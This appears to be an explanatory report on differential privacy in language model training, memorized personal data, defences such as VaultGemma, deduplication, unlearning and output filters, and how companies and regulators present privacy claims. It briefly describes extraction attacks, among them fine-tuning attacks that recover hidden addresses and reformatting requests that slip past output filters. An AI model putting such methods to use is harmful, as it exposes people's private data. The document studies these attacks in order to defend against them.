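None of these experiments used DP fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues mention DP-SGD only as a possible defence that might make models perform worse. Any conclusion about DP therefore has to be inferred from how DP works.

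DP limits the effect of each fine-tuning record, but a hidden record can return through changes that many records cause together. For small steps, training on other data raises the log probability of a hidden record by approximately

$$\Delta\log p\approx\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where Δθ is the total change in the weights, g is the gradient of the record's log probability and φ is the angle between them.

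In the plain DP-SGD example with 1,000 steps, the gradient for Peter's number had length 5, and the noise typically changed the number's log probability by only 0.012. Suppose that later fine-tuning on the chat messages moves the weights a total distance of 10, in a direction that has a cosine of 0.03 with that gradient. The log probability then rises by 5 × 10 × 0.03 = 1.5, which makes a hidden number about 4.5 times as likely. Li and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.03 for randomly chosen answers from the model itself and 0.8 for real records. For ordinary chat messages, the cosine could just as well be zero or negative, and the number would then stay hidden or fade further.

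DP should therefore do little to prevent the return of text that alignment had hidden. If a company fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of informal messages, almost all of them push the model away from the style of a careful assistant, and DP-SGD is designed to preserve changes that so many records share.

Differential privacy should work better against triggers from only a few records. If a single message about another Peter would bring out Peter W.'s number, a strict guarantee would stop that message from raising the chance of a leak by much. The guarantee would help less if the same first name appeared in hundreds of messages.

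An attack like Janus uses so few records that a strict guarantee could limit their combined effect. With 30 records and ε = 0.1, the combined factor is e³, or about 20. If the model revealed 0.11 per cent of the addresses after DP fine-tuning on no records, it could reveal at most about 2.2 per cent after training on the 30, ignoring δ, compared with the 35 per cent that Chen and colleagues measured. At ε = 1 the factor is about ten trillion, so the guarantee sets no useful limit, although the noise might still make the attack fail. A fine-tuning service would have to impose DP on its customers, since an attacker has no reason to choose it.

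DP might also counteract the rise in confidence that makes a faded number easier to sample. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP fine-tuning spread GPT-J's probabilities over more tokens. If it halved the gaps between logits, a digit's probability could fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Counts of text recited after DP fine-tuning can't show which effect is stronger for hidden records, because researchers chose the texts from those a model could already recite.

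After a model is fine-tuned with DP, a customer adapting it or an attacker who has downloaded the weights may train it again without DP. Maria's number is only in the chat messages, so she keeps her protection as long as the new training doesn't use her message. But if the first round hid Peter's number without removing it from the model, the DP guarantee doesn't limit the chance that the new training will bring it back.

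## Methods that protect the pretraining data

Developers can limit the chance that later training brings back memorized personal data by using differential privacy from the first step of pretraining. Under the post-processing rule, prompts and further training can't weaken the base model's privacy guarantee unless new data contains the same personal information. Developers can also clean the pretraining data, edit the finished model or filter its output. These methods are usually much less expensive but don't provide a comparable guarantee.

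### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained with DP from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025), describes training it on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2, one of Google's ordinary open models. The team cut the text into about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

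The training plan came from earlier experiments on how model size, data and computing power trade off under DP. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT models, which fill in masked words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and at 18 noise levels. They found that the best model size is much smaller with DP. For training that used 10²² arithmetic operations, it was about 100 million parameters with DP and about 10 billion without. Ordinary training works well with about 20 tokens per parameter, but for DP training at ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000.

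Extra computing power also eventually stopped helping. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, enough for a 114-million-parameter model. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-parameter model well could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and roughly 10²³ operations. VaultGemma reached a stricter ε partly because its guarantee treats each of the 13 billion sequences as if it came from a different person.

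Google trained VaultGemma for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its TPU chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences per step. The training covered about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the corpus, and took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The large batches keep the noise small relative to the gradients. With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a billion weights, the noise vector is about 4 per cent as long as the longest possible sum of clipped gradients. In the earlier GPT-2 fine-tuning example, with batches of 1,024, the noise vector was about nine times as long as the longest possible sum. Google also sampled each batch in the random way that the privacy calculation assumes, which many developers don't do.

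To test for memorization, the team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, allowing differences of up to 10 per cent. It never did, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some samples. If the samples had come at random from the whole corpus, the true rate would be below about 3 in a million with 95 per cent confidence, which could still mean 38,000 sequences. The test also covered only long passages, so it provides little direct evidence about whether the model memorized something as short as a ten-digit number.

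VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy. Its scores are closer to those of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
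| Social IQa (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma lost 3 points on questions about social situations but more than 28 on factual questions. One reason may be that DP-SGD limits what the model can learn from anything that appears in only one sequence, whether it's a private phone number or an obscure but harmless fact.

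Ramesh and colleagues also found weaker factual recall in VaultGemma, using the same article-writing test as for GPT-J. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

| Model | AI topics | New science articles | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

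VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 XL on the science articles, even though VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 XL could not have, since they were written after its release. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DP, because Gemma 3 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but trained on different data, and Gemma 2 2B trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters. Ramesh and colleagues considered it too expensive to train two models that differ only in DP.

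As of late 2026, no model larger than VaultGemma appears to have been trained with DP throughout pretraining. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first language model of its size trained from scratch with DP, but uses DP only for fine-tuning. In the June 2026 conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies to protect their fine-tuning data.

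### A person who appears in several sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee compares the model with one trained without a single sequence. If Peter's number is in two sequences, we have to remove them one at a time and apply the inequality twice. Write P₂ for the probability of some outcome with both sequences in the data, P₁ with one and P₀ with neither:

$$P_2\le e^{\varepsilon}P_1+\delta\le e^{2\varepsilon}P_0+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

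For k sequences the same argument gives

$$P_k\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_0+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

The effective ε is therefore kε, and the effective δ grows almost as fast as the permitted ratio. A model that never trained on Peter's number has about one chance in ten billion of guessing all ten digits. VaultGemma's settings give the following limits for one attempt.

| Sequences containing the number | Permitted ratio | Highest chance of outputting the number |
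|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 403 | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 7,100 |
| 10 | 485 million | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 26 billion | No limit |

The limits are weaker if the model can guess part of the number. If it can infer the area code from a town's name, only seven digits remain to guess, and the limit disappears at nine sequences. Repeated attempts also weaken the limits. With seven sequences and 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success could be as high as 12 per cent. These are worst cases, so the actual risk may be far lower, and a calculation designed for groups of sequences might give tighter limits.

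VaultGemma's developers sampled text from better sources more often, so a single document could enter the training mixture up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. Peter's number could therefore appear in seven sequences even if it were on only one web page. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units. The privacy calculation already accounts for the four passes over the corpus, so they don't weaken the guarantee further.

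In *VaultGemma*, a shorter announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that, as a result, the model essentially can't provide a fact that occurs in only one sequence. If many sequences contain relevant information, it generally can. Learning common knowledge requires this, but a phone number repeated across many sequences is no less private.

Sinha and McKenna recommend a per-user guarantee wherever developers can match text to people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, gives the same advice, with the example of a bank account number that recurs across one person's records. For emails and chats, it describes a version that links each message to everyone involved, not only the sender. That version would suit Peter's case, but a web corpus rarely identifies everyone a page concerns, and a single page may list thousands of people.

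### Starting with public data

Another approach is to pretrain briefly without DP on data that seems safe, then continue with DP on the rest. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, explained why this helps by estimating how much each training example can lower the loss. With the best learning rate, the improvement per example is

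$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\lVert G\rVert^4}{B\,G^{\top}HG+\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)+\dfrac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{B\,c^2}}$$

Here G and H are the gradient and Hessian of the average loss, B is the batch size, Σ describes how much gradients vary between examples, and c is the average factor by which clipping shrinks them. The last term in the denominator comes from the privacy noise and is large when the loss curves sharply, because random movements of the weights then do more harm.

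In tests on an image model, the total curvature rose early in pretraining and stayed high for many passes over the data, but it fell quickly during fine-tuning. A short period of ordinary training can therefore take a model through part of the stage where noise harms training most. With public data making up 10 per cent of the total, Bu and colleagues reached 41.5 per cent accuracy at ε = 8 on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled images. The main results are for images, so they don't establish how well the method would work on a language model.

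The privacy guarantee does not cover people whose data is in the public part. If a developer chose a random tenth of a web corpus as the public part, a number that appeared in seven documents would have a 52 per cent chance of appearing there at least once. The method's safety therefore depends on how the public data is selected. Even if all seven documents were in the protected part, ε = 8 per document would give Peter no useful guarantee, because the effective ε for the seven together would be 56.

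### Cleaning the pretraining data

If a developer removes every copy of Peter's number before training, the model can produce it only by guessing, so Peter is as well protected as he would be by a perfect privacy guarantee. However, finding every copy is difficult.

Filters for personal data usually combine patterns, such as ten digits with the usual punctuation, with models that recognize names and addresses. VaultGemma's developers filtered out "certain personal information", but their report gives no miss rate. A filter that found 95 per cent of the roughly 307,000 phone numbers in the Pile would still miss about 15,000. If Peter's number appeared seven times and the filter missed each copy independently, the chance that at least one remained would be 30 per cent. In practice, misses tend to occur together, because a filter that can't recognize an unusual format will miss every copy in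 that format.

A stricter filter also removes more harmless text, because many strings that look like phone numbers are something else. Pattern matching cannot find a private story that identifies someone without giving a name or number.

Deduplication removes repeated documents or long repeated passages, and the developer doesn't need to know which data is sensitive. It works because memorization rises faster than the number of copies. In one experiment that Xiong and colleagues describe, a model trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data.

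Deduplication compares passages, so it misses the same fact in different words. If a company directory, a forum post and a club newsletter each gave Peter's number in their own words, it would keep all three. It could therefore remove most copies of the number and still leave varied mentions, which in Hubble made details easier to look up by name than exact copies did.

Deduplication works especially well with DP pretraining, because removing copies lowers k. For a number in seven identical sequences, keeping only one would lower VaultGemma's limit from 1 in 7,100 to 1 in 1.2 billion. In 2022, Zhao and colleagues combined redaction and deduplication with DP-SGD in a method called confidentially redacted training. Xiong and colleagues report that it gave strong protection with little loss in language-modelling performance.

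Wei and colleagues concluded from Hubble that developers should dilute sensitive text and place it early in training. This advice is harder to follow on a real web corpus. Adding more web text lowers the risk for people already in the corpus, but it also brings in other people's records and exposes them. To place sensitive text early, a developer must first identify it, and in most cases a developer who can do that could remove it instead. Early placement makes more sense for a whole source that is useful but risky, such as a collection of forum posts.

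Carefully chosen corpora avoid some of these problems. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports pretraining GPT-2 Medium on a mixture of 16 sources from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The method uses DP to choose a mixture suited to the private data. On mathematical web pages, at ε = 1, perplexity was about 13 per cent lower than with an equal mixture. Developers can therefore get more from a limited public corpus by choosing the mixture well, but the DP guarantee doesn't cover people whose data is in the 16 sources.

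An open licence lets a developer copy a text, but it doesn't show that the people mentioned in the text agreed to this. Even a corpus built entirely from volunteers' messages may contain Peter's number if a friend who volunteered had sent it to someone. A consent-based corpus would protect him fully only if the volunteers or the developer also removed other people's details.

### Unlearning and editing

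Retraining a model without a memorized record is the surest way to remove it, but also takes the most computation. Approximate unlearning instead changes the existing weights, without a formal guarantee of removal. Xiong and colleagues cite a comparison in which such methods needed less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of retraining.

Some of these methods train the model to make memorized text less likely. ParaPO, a 2025 method, finds passages that a model can recite, has another model summarize them, and trains the first model to prefer the summaries over the originals. This reduced recitation but slightly lowered scores in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. The summaries would also have to leave out Peter's number, or the training could reinforce it.

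Editing methods change a few selected weights directly. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, worked on the MLP blocks, where earlier studies had found much of a model's memorized text. The output of such a block is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i a_i(h)\,v_i$$

The input h determines how strongly each neuron responds, aᵢ, and the vector vᵢ determines how that response changes the scores of possible next tokens. Disabling a neuron would also remove its contribution to other text. Hakimi and colleagues instead keep the response and change vᵢ so that it adds less to the memorized token's score, while altering the scores of other tokens as little as possible. They make at most five such changes for each text, at the positions where a small change should have the largest effect.

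The test used 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce almost exactly. After editing with the new method, the model still reproduced 155 of them (24.45 per cent) in at least one of 21 outputs. After editing with REVS, the closest earlier method, it reproduced 32.02 per cent. The new method also made about 75 times fewer changes to the weights.

These figures don't directly measure how well personal data is protected. The test counted a 20-token passage as recovered if it was similar enough to the original, so a model could pass while still revealing Peter's number if it changed most of the surrounding words. All the outputs also started from the original prompt, while an attacker could try others. Hakimi and colleagues aim only to suppress a given continuation and don't claim to remove the underlying information.

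A removed record may also return after further training. The attack in *Sleeping Secrets* recovered almost nothing extra from one GPT-2 model after unlearning, but fine-tuning did bring back book passages that alignment had suppressed. Fine-tuning may also undo unlearning that only trains a model to avoid a text.

DP fine-tuning can help an edit last for someone like Tom, whose number is also in a chat message. If a developer removed his number from the base model and then fine-tuned without DP, the model could relearn it from the message. A strict DP guarantee would limit the effect of that one message, but the chat data as a whole could still bring back a number that the edit had only hidden.

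The developer can also remove Peter's number after DP fine-tuning. This doesn't weaken the guarantee for the chat messages, as long as the removal doesn't use them again. In either case, the developer needs to know which records to remove. A company that downloads a base model often can't search the model's pretraining data, and a list of phone numbers to unlearn would be sensitive too.

### Filtering the output

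An output filter checks text as the model generates it and does not change the model's weights. MemFree, which Ippolito and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores every sequence of n consecutive tokens from the training data. If the model's next token would complete a stored sequence, MemFree picks a different token.

MemFree stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored item but sometimes reports one that isn't there. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the table needs about 19 bits per sequence, or about 31 terabytes for 13 trillion different sequences, which is about as many as VaultGemma's corpus could contain. At that rate, a text of 500 tokens would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

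As Xiong and colleagues point out, small changes to a passage are enough to evade the filter. Suppose Peter's page contains "(212) 555-0147". If a user asks for the number with dots between the digits, or spelled out in words, the tokens no longer match. The model could also translate the sentence around the number or put the number in a table. Matching shorter sequences catches more of these variants but also blocks ordinary phrases.

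Blocking everything that looks like a phone number would catch more formats, but it would also block a hospital's public number. The system could instead convert all digits to one standard format and compare them with a list of private numbers. That would work well for phone numbers, but not for a memorized account of an illness. A filter can also reveal private information. If the system blocks one number but repeats similar ones, a user can infer that the blocked number is on the list.

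Newer methods change the model's token probabilities during generation and don't need a list of forbidden text. TokenSwap, which Hakimi and colleagues mention, takes the probabilities of common function words, such as "the" and "of", from a smaller model. This can break up a memorized paragraph, but it wouldn't change the digits of a phone number. Anchored Decoding, from 2026, keeps the model's output close to that of a reference model trained on openly licensed text. If the reference model never trained on a particular phone number, it gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, so keeping the output close enough to the reference model's could make the number hard to extract.

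Activation steering changes the network's internal state as it generates text. Xiong and colleagues describe work in which it reduced recitation by up to 60 per cent, but the result depended heavily on which layer the researchers changed and how strongly. All these defences protect personal data only when people can reach the model solely through a controlled service, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

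### Peter W.'s number under each method

Suppose six websites carry identical copies of Peter's contact page, and a club newsletter gives the same phone number in different words. Each of the seven documents fits in one sequence and enters the corpus once. Without protection, the model completes the number 82 per cent of the time when prompted with the text that precedes it on the contact page.

| Method | Guarantee for Peter | What becomes less likely | What stays exposed |
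|---|---|---|---|
| DP pretraining at ε = 2 per sequence | At most 1 chance in 7,100 per attempt | Any recall of the number, including after later training | Parts of the number that the model can infer from other text |
| Deduplication, then DP pretraining | At most 1 chance in 157 million per attempt | The same, more strongly | The same |
| Public start, then DP at ε = 8 | None with seven documents | Memorization from documents in the protected part | Documents in the public part |
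| Personal-data filter | None, unless it finds all seven copies | Memorization of the number | Copies in formats the filter misses |
| Deduplication alone | None | Memorization from the contact page | One copy of the page, and the newsletter |
| Dilution or early placement | None | Memorization, especially in smaller models | All seven copies, which stay in the corpus |
| Unlearning or editing | None | Completion from the prompts that the developer treats | Other prompts, and possibly recall after further training |
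| Exact-match output filter | Stored strings can't appear in that product | Accidental leaks in the original format | Other formats, and the weights themselves |
| DP fine-tuning | None | Possibly exact recall, through noise | Most or all of the base model's memory of the number |

The figure for deduplication followed by DP is based on the assumption that two sequences remain, one with the contact page and one with the newsletter. If the personal-data filter then found the contact page but missed the newsletter, the limit would fall to 1 in 1.2 billion.

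Whoever trains the base model makes most of these choices. The company in Peter's story, which started from GPT-2, could edit the model or filter its output, but it couldn't clean data that OpenAI had already used. It could also switch to VaultGemma and fine-tune that with DP. Every sequence in the pretraining data and every chat message would then have a finite privacy guarantee, but VaultGemma answers about 11 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size.

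## Privacy claims and how users and regulators read them

Developers who can't accept VaultGemma's loss of quality can start from an ordinary base model and apply DP only to fine-tuning. The best-documented products built this way are phone keyboards, which learn to suggest words from what their users type. Their makers describe in detail how they protect users' typing, but say much less about people whose personal data was in the web text used for pretraining.

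### Keyboards that learn from typing

Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses federated learning, in which each phone trains on its own data and sends back a model update instead of the text. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Google first pretrains a model for each language on multilingual C4, a collection of text from public web pages, and then fine-tunes it on typing data with differential privacy. Pretraining saved about 1,000 rounds of training on users' phones, and fewer rounds allow a stronger privacy guarantee.

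An appendix to the paper describes what the guarantee covers. The guarantee protects everything typed on one device, so a person who types on two phones gets weaker protection. It covers a single training run, but not tuning the settings or choosing the final version. The appendix also notes that Google used "public" C4 data for pretraining. An expert can infer that the guarantee doesn't cover people whose details are in C4, but the appendix doesn't state that the model might repeat those details.

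*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by early 2024 Google had launched more than 30 on-device language models with differential privacy (DP) guarantees in at least 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The model with the smallest ε was trained for 2,000 rounds, with more than 12,000 phones in each round and no phone taking part more than twice. Xu and Zhang write that DP prevents models from "memorizing the unique information in individual user's training data". They correctly limit the claim to users, but it is too strong for the models with a large ε. At 13.69, the guarantee allows one device's data to make an outcome about 880,000 times as likely.

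A later post, *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025), treats "accessible web data and models trained on them as public information", but adds that Google uses further safeguards because of concerns about leaks from public data. The safeguards include software that detects personal details at several stages.

Google now also pretrains Gboard models on synthetic text, which large language models produce by rewriting web articles as phone conversations or making up new conversations. In Google's tests, pretraining on this text made next-word prediction 22.8 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than pretraining on ordinary web text. The large models had no access to users' typing, so they couldn't reveal it. They could still copy memorized web text into the synthetic text, so the safeguards remain necessary.

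Ordinary users get a much simpler account. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* explains that federated learning doesn't send Google what people type. It doesn't mention DP or pretraining on web text.

Microsoft's keyboard, SwiftKey, uses a similar method. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model similar to GPT-2 on up to 11.1 billion tokens from Twitter and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then fine-tuned it on typing from up to 6.8 million users, with a target ε of 14. They replaced names and other identifying terms in the typing data with a placeholder, but they describe no such step for the tweets and web pages. Microsoft's *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* likewise says the company's wider programme aims to protect customers' data.

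Abouelenin and colleagues write that they need to guarantee resistance to membership tests. An ε of 14 can't guarantee this, because it allows a test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent to identify more than 99.99 per cent of members. The model may well resist such tests in practice, but only experiments could show that.

Gboard and SwiftKey are unlikely to reveal much of their pretraining data. Gboard's models have 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters and SwiftKey's takes up about 6 megabytes, so they have little room for memorized text. They also choose from a fixed list of 10,000 to 30,000 words, so they can't suggest a phone number or an unusual surname as a word unless it is on that list.

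### Tools for other companies

Tools that fine-tune general text generators pose a greater risk. NVIDIA's *Private by Design* describes one such tool, NeMo Safe Synthesizer, which produces synthetic versions of sensitive tables, such as patient records. It fine-tunes one of three pretrained models using LoRA, with DP as an option. By default, it first replaces the personal details in the customer's table with invented ones, but this doesn't remove anything the base model has already memorized. If that model had memorized Peter W.'s contact details and generated a row with his name, it could fill in his real phone number.

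NVIDIA's documentation page *Differential Privacy* says that removing or changing one record has "only a negligible effect" on the result, but the tool's default ε of 8 is too loose to guarantee that. Neither NVIDIA page discusses personal information in the base models' pretraining data.

Companies also describe the same values of ε differently. NVIDIA's *Differential Privacy Tutorial* calls privacy moderate at ε between 6 and 10 and weak above 10, yet recommends starting with ε between 8 and 12. Xu and Zhang call a guarantee of ε = 10 reasonable. By NVIDIA's standard, Gboard's model with ε = 13.69 has weak privacy.

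The scope of a privacy claim can change within one article. In *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024) explain how Google fine-tunes a language model with DP and uses it to generate synthetic text. They say that this text does not compromise the privacy of "users who contributed their data to the sensitive dataset", which describes the guarantee correctly. But they also say that all uses of the synthetic text are privacy-preserving, which is true only for the fine-tuning data. Google used the method to train a classifier that detects inappropriate content, and this classifier can't output a phone number because it only labels text.

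Sinha's 2026 talk is more precise, giving the aim as "protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction attacks".

None of these companies reports a case in which a product fine-tuned with DP revealed personal data from pretraining. This is only mildly reassuring, because such leaks would be hard to recognize. A user who sees a stranger's phone number can't tell whether the model learned it from the web or from another user, or made it up.

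### The objection to calling these models private

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini make the main argument against describing pretrained models fine-tuned with differential privacy as private. Their position paper on public pretraining won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 (AIhub's interview with Kamath, *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining*, 2024).

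The argument starts from the idea that privacy depends on context. Information people share for one purpose can still be sensitive elsewhere, even if anyone can look it up. Peter's contact details, for example, were online because he had included them with technical documents in a report to the government.

Some training data comes from people who never chose to publish it. Tramèr and colleagues describe a transcript in GPT-2's training data of several thousand chat-room messages about sensitive political topics. The participants probably didn't know they were being recorded. The paper also cites a news report about a programmer who accidentally uploaded the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, reportedly memorized the key, and another user took the money.

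If a model advertised as private reveals someone's details and that person asks why, the company can only answer that it didn't consider those details worth protecting. Tramèr and colleagues expect few people to find this satisfactory, so they object to calling the model privacy-preserving.

Tramèr and colleagues also fear that people will blame differential privacy itself for such leaks. Distrust could then spread to organizations that apply it to all the sensitive data they collect, such as the US Census Bureau. Ordinary language models can leak the same web text, but Tramèr and colleagues consider the leak worse when a developer advertises the model as private, because this weakens the meaning of "private".

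A related misunderstanding is that DP hides users' data from the company that runs the model. DP limits what a trained model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't stop the company from reading what users type. The best results with DP fine-tuning came from models too large for a phone, so users would have to send their text to a company's servers. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that capable small models have appeared since they wrote the paper. Gboard and SwiftKey avoid the problem by running their keyboard models on the phone.

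### Is an accurate guarantee enough?

Companies can reply that they have promised only what they can prove. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the differential privacy guarantee is rigorous and precise, but they object to calling the result "a privacy-preserving model". They are right that this label suggests protection for everyone whose data the model has learned from. A company can avoid the objection by dropping the label and stating only the guarantee, as in "we trained on your messages with differential privacy".

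Another reply is that the web text was already public, so the original publication caused any loss of privacy. Tramèr and colleagues compare the model to someone who collects another person's scattered details and posts them in one easily accessible place. They consider this harmful even if each detail was already available, but they present that as a moral judgement and leave legal responsibility aside.

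The reply is more convincing for some information than for others. If a plumber advertises a phone number, a model that repeats it does little harm. The reply is much weaker for the people in the chat-room transcript, who never agreed to publication. It also weakens over time. Peter can ask a website to take down his page, but that won't remove his number from models that have already memorized it.

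Tramèr and colleagues question whether better explanations of DP from companies would be enough, since people already struggle to understand the guarantee when it covers all the data. Fine-tuning a pretrained model makes this harder, because people must also understand that some of the data has no protection. Many don't know what information about them is online.

A better explanation would still help Maria, who could read it before deciding whether to share her chat messages. It would do little for Peter, who may never use the product or see its privacy notice. Even if he read the notice, the model would be no less likely to reveal his number.

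### What people expect

Some evidence suggests that descriptions of DP mislead people. In *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles found that people care about the kinds of leaks that DP limits, and are more willing to share private information when such leaks are less likely. But they also found that the descriptions organizations actually use set people's expectations "haphazardly" and can mislead them, depending on how the organization applies DP.

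Some systems add noise on a person's own device, before the organization receives any data. In Gboard, the server adds the noise, so users have to trust Google to do it correctly. A description that is accurate for one of these systems could mislead readers about the other.

These findings support the claim that people can misunderstand an accurate guarantee, but they don't show that a leak of pretraining data would make people distrust the census. The study examined people's expectations and their willingness to share data. It did not cover models pretrained on web text or how people react after a leak. Tramèr and colleagues predict the loss of trust but don't measure it.

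Distrust would spread this way only if people also connected the leak with DP. Gboard's help page doesn't mention the term, so a user who saw a leak would probably blame Google or the keyboard. People who already know about DP, such as journalists and privacy officers, are more likely to make the connection, and their opinions could influence others.

An experiment could test the prediction by showing three groups the same leaked phone number. The first group would read that the model was "private", the second would read an accurate account of both training stages, and the third would get no privacy claim. Researchers would then ask all participants whether they would answer a census protected by DP. If the first group was less willing than the third, the label would have damaged trust. If the second group was as willing as the third, that would support the reply that better explanation is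 enough.

### What official bodies say

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), its final guidance on judging claims about DP. The guidance is for policymakers and business owners as well as engineers. Near and colleagues arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice, which they call privacy hazards.

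When it announced the guidelines, NIST said a lack of standards can make DP hard to use well. It gave the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. DP only limits changes in probability, so it doesn't support an absolute guarantee.

A NIST notice describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to people "when their information appears in a dataset". A buyer of a model trained in two stages should therefore first ask which dataset the guarantee covers.

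European data protection law asks a broader question. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so it matters whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this at the request of the Irish authority. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions for a model trained on personal data:

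- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used in training. The authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

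The test covers the whole model, so a guarantee for the fine-tuning data alone can't satisfy it. Suppose the company in Peter's story could show that the risk to every user who sent chat messages was insignificant. The model would still fail if it completed Peter's number 82 per cent of the time. A low average risk wouldn't help, because the conditions apply to each person.

The EDPB lists DP among the measures authorities should consider, but no single measure is conclusive. It also says that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Ideally, a company's records should describe the protective measures for each source of training data, including measures taken by outside suppliers. This could be difficult for a company that uses another developer's base model.

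A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal, but the GDPR applies to it, so the company responsible for it needs a legal basis for using the personal data and must respect people's rights. If another developer trained the base model, the company should also check whether that developer used personal data unlawfully. The EDPB adds that the GDPR's fairness principle forbids processing personal data in ways that mislead people. An authority could ask whether a company misled people by calling its model "private".

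National authorities had no common position before the EDPB's opinion. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. On that view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. The EDPB instead found that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that authorities must judge each model separately.

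The disagreement matters more to Peter before a product reveals his number, because it affects whether a company that merely stores the model is already processing his data. After that, he could complain about the output under either view.

### A privacy statement for both stages

An accurate statement has to cover people in the pretraining data as well as the company's own users. The company in Peter's story could write the following, with test results invented for the example:

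> This model is based on GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages without differential privacy. Some of those pages contained personal information, including contact details and private conversations, and the model may repeat it. We then trained the model on our users' chat messages with differential privacy (ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹² for each message). If the model would have a 1 per cent chance of revealing something when trained without one of your messages, it has at most about a 1.1 per cent chance when trained with it. The protection is weaker if you sent many messages or if other people's messages mention you. It does not cover our choice of settings, which we made by comparing versions of the model on the same messages. Before release, we prompted the model for 10,000 phone numbers from web pages, and it completed 12. Other prompts might reveal more. If you tell us that the model has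 shown information about you, we will try to block it in our service, but we cannot remove it from other copies of GPT-2.

The details about individual messages and the choice of settings follow Gboard's appendix. Readers learn about the pretraining data from the test results. Few people will read three paragraphs before using a chat service, so the company could put a shorter version on the sign-up screen: "We limit what our model can learn from any one of your messages. It first learned from web pages without that limit, and it may repeat personal details from them."
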